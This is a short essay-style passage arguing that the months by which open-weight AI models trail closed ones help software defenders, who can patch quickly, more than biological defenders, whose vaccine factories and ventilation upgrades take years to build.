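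Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months, and this delay helps defenders more against some dangers than others. A software company can fix a flaw and send customers the update within days, although many will install it late. Building vaccine factories or improving the ventilation of public buildings takes years. Work on biological defences therefore has to begin before a company finds that its model can help a novice make a weapon.
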